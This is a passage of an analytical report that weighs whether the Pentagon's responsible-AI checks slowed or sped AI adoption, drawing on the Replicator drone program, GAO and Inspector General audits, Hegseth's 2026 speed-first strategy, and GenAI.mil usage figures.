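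Drones were still being produced when Allen left in June, so deliveries could in principle have reached the thousands in the last two months, but no official has shown that they did. The exact figures are classified, and the department gave DefenseScoop none. The Washington Times (2025) interviewed a dozen people and concluded that only hundreds seemed to have arrived by the deadline. Hicks and Sherman wrote that they could not say whether the goal was met on time, and that it might have been met since. On the available evidence, Replicator probably failed the test Hicks had set.

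The US military has made some use of Replicator. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it.

### What caused the shortfall

The people who spoke to The Washington Times disagreed about the cause. Some in industry blamed the acquisition process, which they said made it very hard to go from contract to fielded system in the time Hicks had allowed. Defense analyst Bill Greenwalt had predicted this to Congress in October 2023. Others said DIU had favored newcomers, some of which had only prototypes. Wildfires in California may have disrupted some production.

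A former official blamed the Trump administration for treating Replicator as a very low priority. Another said DIU had to buy drones itself during the transition because the services were buying fewer. Political neglect may have contributed, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the initiative had made "enormous strides," according to a Responsible Statecraft article skeptical of such praise.

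Funding also came late. Hicks had counted on a normal budget process for the roughly $1 billion she planned to spend over two years. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and passed no regular one for 2025, so her staff had to find money in other accounts. Hicks and Sherman described these problems in detail but did not blame the shortfall on them. Manufacturing is another plausible bottleneck. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that component shortages slowed deliveries in 2026 for Drone Dominance, a later Pentagon drone program.

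No one in these accounts blamed responsible AI rules for delays. Hicks had an obvious reason not to, but the industry sources had no such reason, and some of them anonymously criticized DIU and the acquisition process. Their silence about the rules is moderate evidence that the rules were not a major cause of delay, but it does not rule out smaller delays. Hicks and Sherman included testers among the many officials who generally must approve a program, so industry's complaints about the acquisition process could have included slow testing.

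This gives some support to the weaker claim, since the initiative seems to have run into trouble for other reasons, but almost none to the stronger one. Hicks and Sherman drew five lessons from Replicator, about goals, incentives, leadership, follow-through and communication, and none was that trustworthy AI had sped up the initiative.

Replicator may also have been an easy test of the rules. Under Directive 3000.09, weapons that attack only targets a human has selected generally do not need the senior review. If most of the early attack drones worked this way, as the choice of the Switchblade 600 suggests, few of them would have needed a review that could delay them. The software for coordinating groups of drones would have been a harder test, but the department has not published how long any review of it took.

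## Tests of the claim: government audits and the speed-first policy of 2026

The department carried out only part of its plan for responsible AI, so the pace of adoption since 2022 may not show whether Hicks was right. GAO reported on 14 October 2026, in a review that a Senate report on the 2025 defense bill had called for, that the CDAO's records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed it.

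### A plan half carried out

The work of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was central to Hicks's argument. Officials told GAO that the division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. As of February 2026, the office had filled three. In August 2025 the department had moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary's supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering, and officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the remaining posts during the reorganization that followed.

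The Responsible AI Working Council, which Hicks created in 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn about other offices' practices while building its own oversight structure. The council meets again but still has no charter that sets out its members' duties or how often they should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

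Most of that gap fell under the Trump administration, but the meetings stopped while Hicks and Plumb were still in office.

A program in this state is a weak test of the stronger claim, that responsible AI makes adoption faster. If adoption was slow, Hicks's supporters can say the department never really tried her approach, and an office with three specialists can't get much of the credit if it was fast. But the poor staffing also counts somewhat against the plan, because a method that works only when the Pentagon fills scarce specialist posts and keeps dozens of offices coordinated may not be a practical way to speed up adoption.

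### What ten AI projects had done

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of steps on its own.

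| Subject | What the ten respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
| Requirements that matched the responsible AI tenets | 4 said there were none |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified them and 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it and 3 did not know |

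Oversight bodies were more common than work on the systems themselves. This matters for the argument about trust, because the existence of a committee does little to make soldiers trust a system. In the four cases where nobody had identified the operational risks, users could hardly have known when to rely on the system.

Some of the obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much military work takes place. The Air Force respondent said that companies did not disclose enough about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models, which makes the traceable principle difficult to follow even for a willing team.

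GAO cautioned that its results do not generalize to the whole department. CDAO officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. The results also describe only safeguards, so they can't show whether the four projects without matching requirements reached their users sooner than the others, or whether those users trusted what they received.

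GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both. The staffing work may take a while. GAO had previously asked the CDAO for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and still listed that request as open in September 2025. The department had planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish.

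### Unclear authority

The department's inspector general had found a different kind of delay in its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* governance of AI, published on 14 November 2024, while Plumb was running the office (CDAO). The inspector general had planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI as well as how it made policy, but found enough problems with policy to drop buying and development and leave them for a possible later review.

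Hicks had ordered that the CDAO have a charter by 1 June 2022. The charter was still a draft in June 2024, as were the accompanying instruction on AI and the plan for carrying out the 2023 adoption strategy. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO in 2022, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for it.

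The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI as a result. The CDAO partly disputed this. Its acting policy chief, John Turner, said staff had been following written guidance for months and the real obstacle was the department's separate, poorly connected organizations. The inspector general accepted the finished guidance and closed the recommendation for it, but kept the one about the charter open.

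These disputes had little to do with ethics. Like the slow acquisition that Austin complained about in 2021, they could delay a project whether or not its team tested the model for bias. That fits the weaker claim better than the stronger one, because more trust among users would not have settled who was in charge.

A 2026 GAO study of 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other federal agencies is the closest thing to the missing review of buying. The challenges GAO identified included traditional acquisition time frames, early testing and continuous evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Both sides of the argument about speed can cite these findings, because Hicks and her successors wanted to remove barriers such as slow contracting, and Gregory Allen warned about poor early testing in 2022.

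### Hegseth's case for speed

Pete Hegseth set out the opposing view in an AI strategy memo on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He called for an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend, so Hegseth was willing to accept some misbehavior in return for speed.

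He also listed "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including testing and certification, the authority-to-operate approval that software needs, and slow contracting and hiring. Officials were to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

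The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, which leaves some important checks in place, such as the operational testing that Congress requires by law for major weapon programs. But the AI Ethical Principles, issued in a secretary's memo, and the Pathway, signed by a deputy secretary, are department policy. So is Directive 3000.09, which requires senior reviews of autonomous weapons. On its face, the board's authority could extend to all three.

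Biden-era officials did not fully answer a good argument for Hegseth's position. Commercial AI models improve so quickly that a delay can do more harm than the wait itself. Hegseth told the CDAO to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a company releases a better model every four months and the military's checks take two months. Troops then have the newest model only half the time. If the checks take one month, they have it three-quarters of the time. In the earlier break-even example, the checks were worthwhile partly because the team did them only once. Here it would have to repeat them for every release.

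The argument is weaker for systems where a fault can kill people. Troops who wait two months for a new chatbot still have the old one, and the improvement may be small. A new version of targeting software could perform better on average and still fail badly in conditions that the old one handled well. The Pathway had also counted slowness as a risk, but it let the balance between speed and safety depend on how dangerous each system was, whereas Hegseth set that balance in advance for military AI in general.

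His strategy does share one idea with Martell's, since it calls for putting AI in operators' hands and collecting their feedback within days.

### A new meaning for responsible AI

Hegseth kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Department of War gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for model objectivity, which would become a main criterion for buying models.

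The memo did not repeal the five ethical principles, though Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his instructions. Objectivity overlaps with the old concern about unintended bias, but that section of the memo doesn't mention auditing a system, testing it within defined uses or being able to switch it off. A project could meet the new description of responsible AI without doing most of the work Hicks had in mind.

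The department's buyers had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language prevents suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in the resulting dispute the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September and that the ruling still stood in mid-November, after Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

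The contract term mostly concerns who decides how the military uses AI, and affects speed only indirectly. It may allow wider use of a model, but it does not shorten testing. It could slow adoption if the best supplier for a job refuses to sign. The department's own checks are separate from a company's restrictions, so Hegseth could have removed the restrictions and kept the checks.

### The growth of GenAI.mil

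The best evidence for moving fast comes from GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. The department launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million. He said earlier use had been low because people did not know where to go and "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

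That is nearly a nineteenfold increase in six months, but both numbers need qualifying. The Air Force had run an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, since June 2024, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The 80,000 figure must have left out most of them, perhaps because it counted only people then using certain commercial tools. Michael also said the 1.5 million used AI "every day". That is hard to believe, because eleven days later the CDAO (2026) said that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil, which sounds like a running total.

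It is fairer to compare running totals of users. NIPRGPT gained about 39,000 new users a month over 18 months, and GenAI.mil gained about 267,000 a month over its first six, so GenAI.mil still spread roughly seven times as fast. Its use kept growing after that. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's figure for the site's weekly use, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports on its heaviest users. This growth came under leaders who put speed first.

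Several other things changed at the same time, however. The models were much better than those of 2023, when Hicks thought that most commercial systems were too immature to meet the ethical rules. Michael pointed out that staff already knew such tools from home. The department also pushed staff hard to use them. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Hegseth told the whole workforce to "log in, learn it" and make AI part of every day. Posters on Pentagon walls carried the same message with his picture. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Navy had made the site its "mandated platform". The Air Force closed NIPRGPT three weeks after the launch, so some of the new users came because they had lost their old chatbot.

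Trust seems to have mattered less at the start than Hicks would have expected. The launch so surprised employees that many suspected a hoax or a virus, yet the site had 1.1 million users two months later, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). This counts against the stronger claim for office software. People can learn to trust a chatbot by using it at home, and if it writes a poor job description, they can throw the draft away.

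Officers don't use targeting aids at home, though. Michael said he was talking about "the average employee", not troops in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. He expected more demanding uses to follow as people became familiar with the tools and the department had "the right policies in place". This is fairly close to what Biden-era officials had argued about riskier systems.

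The user numbers are also weak evidence of results. Michael described a report to Congress that would once have taken 200 hours of staff time and now took five. Another official said that a team had used the site to write its best such report in five years. But Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, noted that the quality of the work remained unproven. She also cited a survey by the software company WalkMe, in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools to do a task by hand and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks. WalkMe sells software meant to increase adoption, and its respondents were not soldiers. Still, the survey suggests that distrust may limit what people use AI for even when they log in.

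GenAI.mil also had checks. The department cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information and offered training, for which 50,000 people had signed up by June. An Air Force spokesperson said that lessons from NIPRGPT had been "foundational" in setting guardrails for the department. OpenAI's ChatGPT, announced for the site in February, went live only on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Hegseth's 30-day target applies to new releases, and a supplier's first installation may well take longer, but even his department evidently thought that an office chatbot needed months of tests. GenAI.mil is therefore better evidence that checks and rapid adoption can go together than that dropping checks causes rapid adoption.

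### Replies to the speed-first policy

In its October report, GAO sided with the older argument, saying it was critical for the department to develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it". The endorsement carries some weight because GAO is an independent auditor and was writing two years after Hicks's last speeches. But GAO used the argument to explain why the subject mattered and presented no measurements to support it.

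A more specific reply concerns testing capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of major weapons, to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said a review had found redundant work there. Senator Jack Reed, the leading Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might not be able to oversee critical programs properly.

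Reed was mainly worried about safety and waste, but the cut could also delay programs. The office still has to approve the test plans of the programs it oversees. If half as many people review the same number of plans, approval may take longer. The cut would speed programs up only if the office required less of them, or if much of its earlier work was unnecessary.

GAO and Hegseth agree that the Pentagon's testing can delay weapons, but GAO wants to improve the tests, while Hegseth wants to remove them as a barrier. Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for updating the department's testing policies so that troops could get weapons sooner.

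Since leaving office, Hicks has published a history of Replicator and Horowitz has published a study of West Point cadets, but neither gives the stronger claim much direct support.

### Measuring the effect on speed

Neither audit was designed to measure how responsible AI steps change the time to fielding. The inspector general examined policy documents, and GAO examined guidance, implementation and oversight. Hegseth's strategy may produce some of the missing data, because the Department of War told the CDAO to measure how quickly its seven leading AI projects, including GenAI.mil, deploy their systems, how much people use them, and how they affect missions.

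A simple comparison of those numbers would make the checks look slower than they are, because dangerous systems tend to get more checks and also take longer for other reasons. Analysts would have to compare similar projects, record how much rework followed, and count the systems that units received and then stopped using. The CDAO is to rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, which gives managers who want to rank high a reason to skip checks whose benefits would appear only later.
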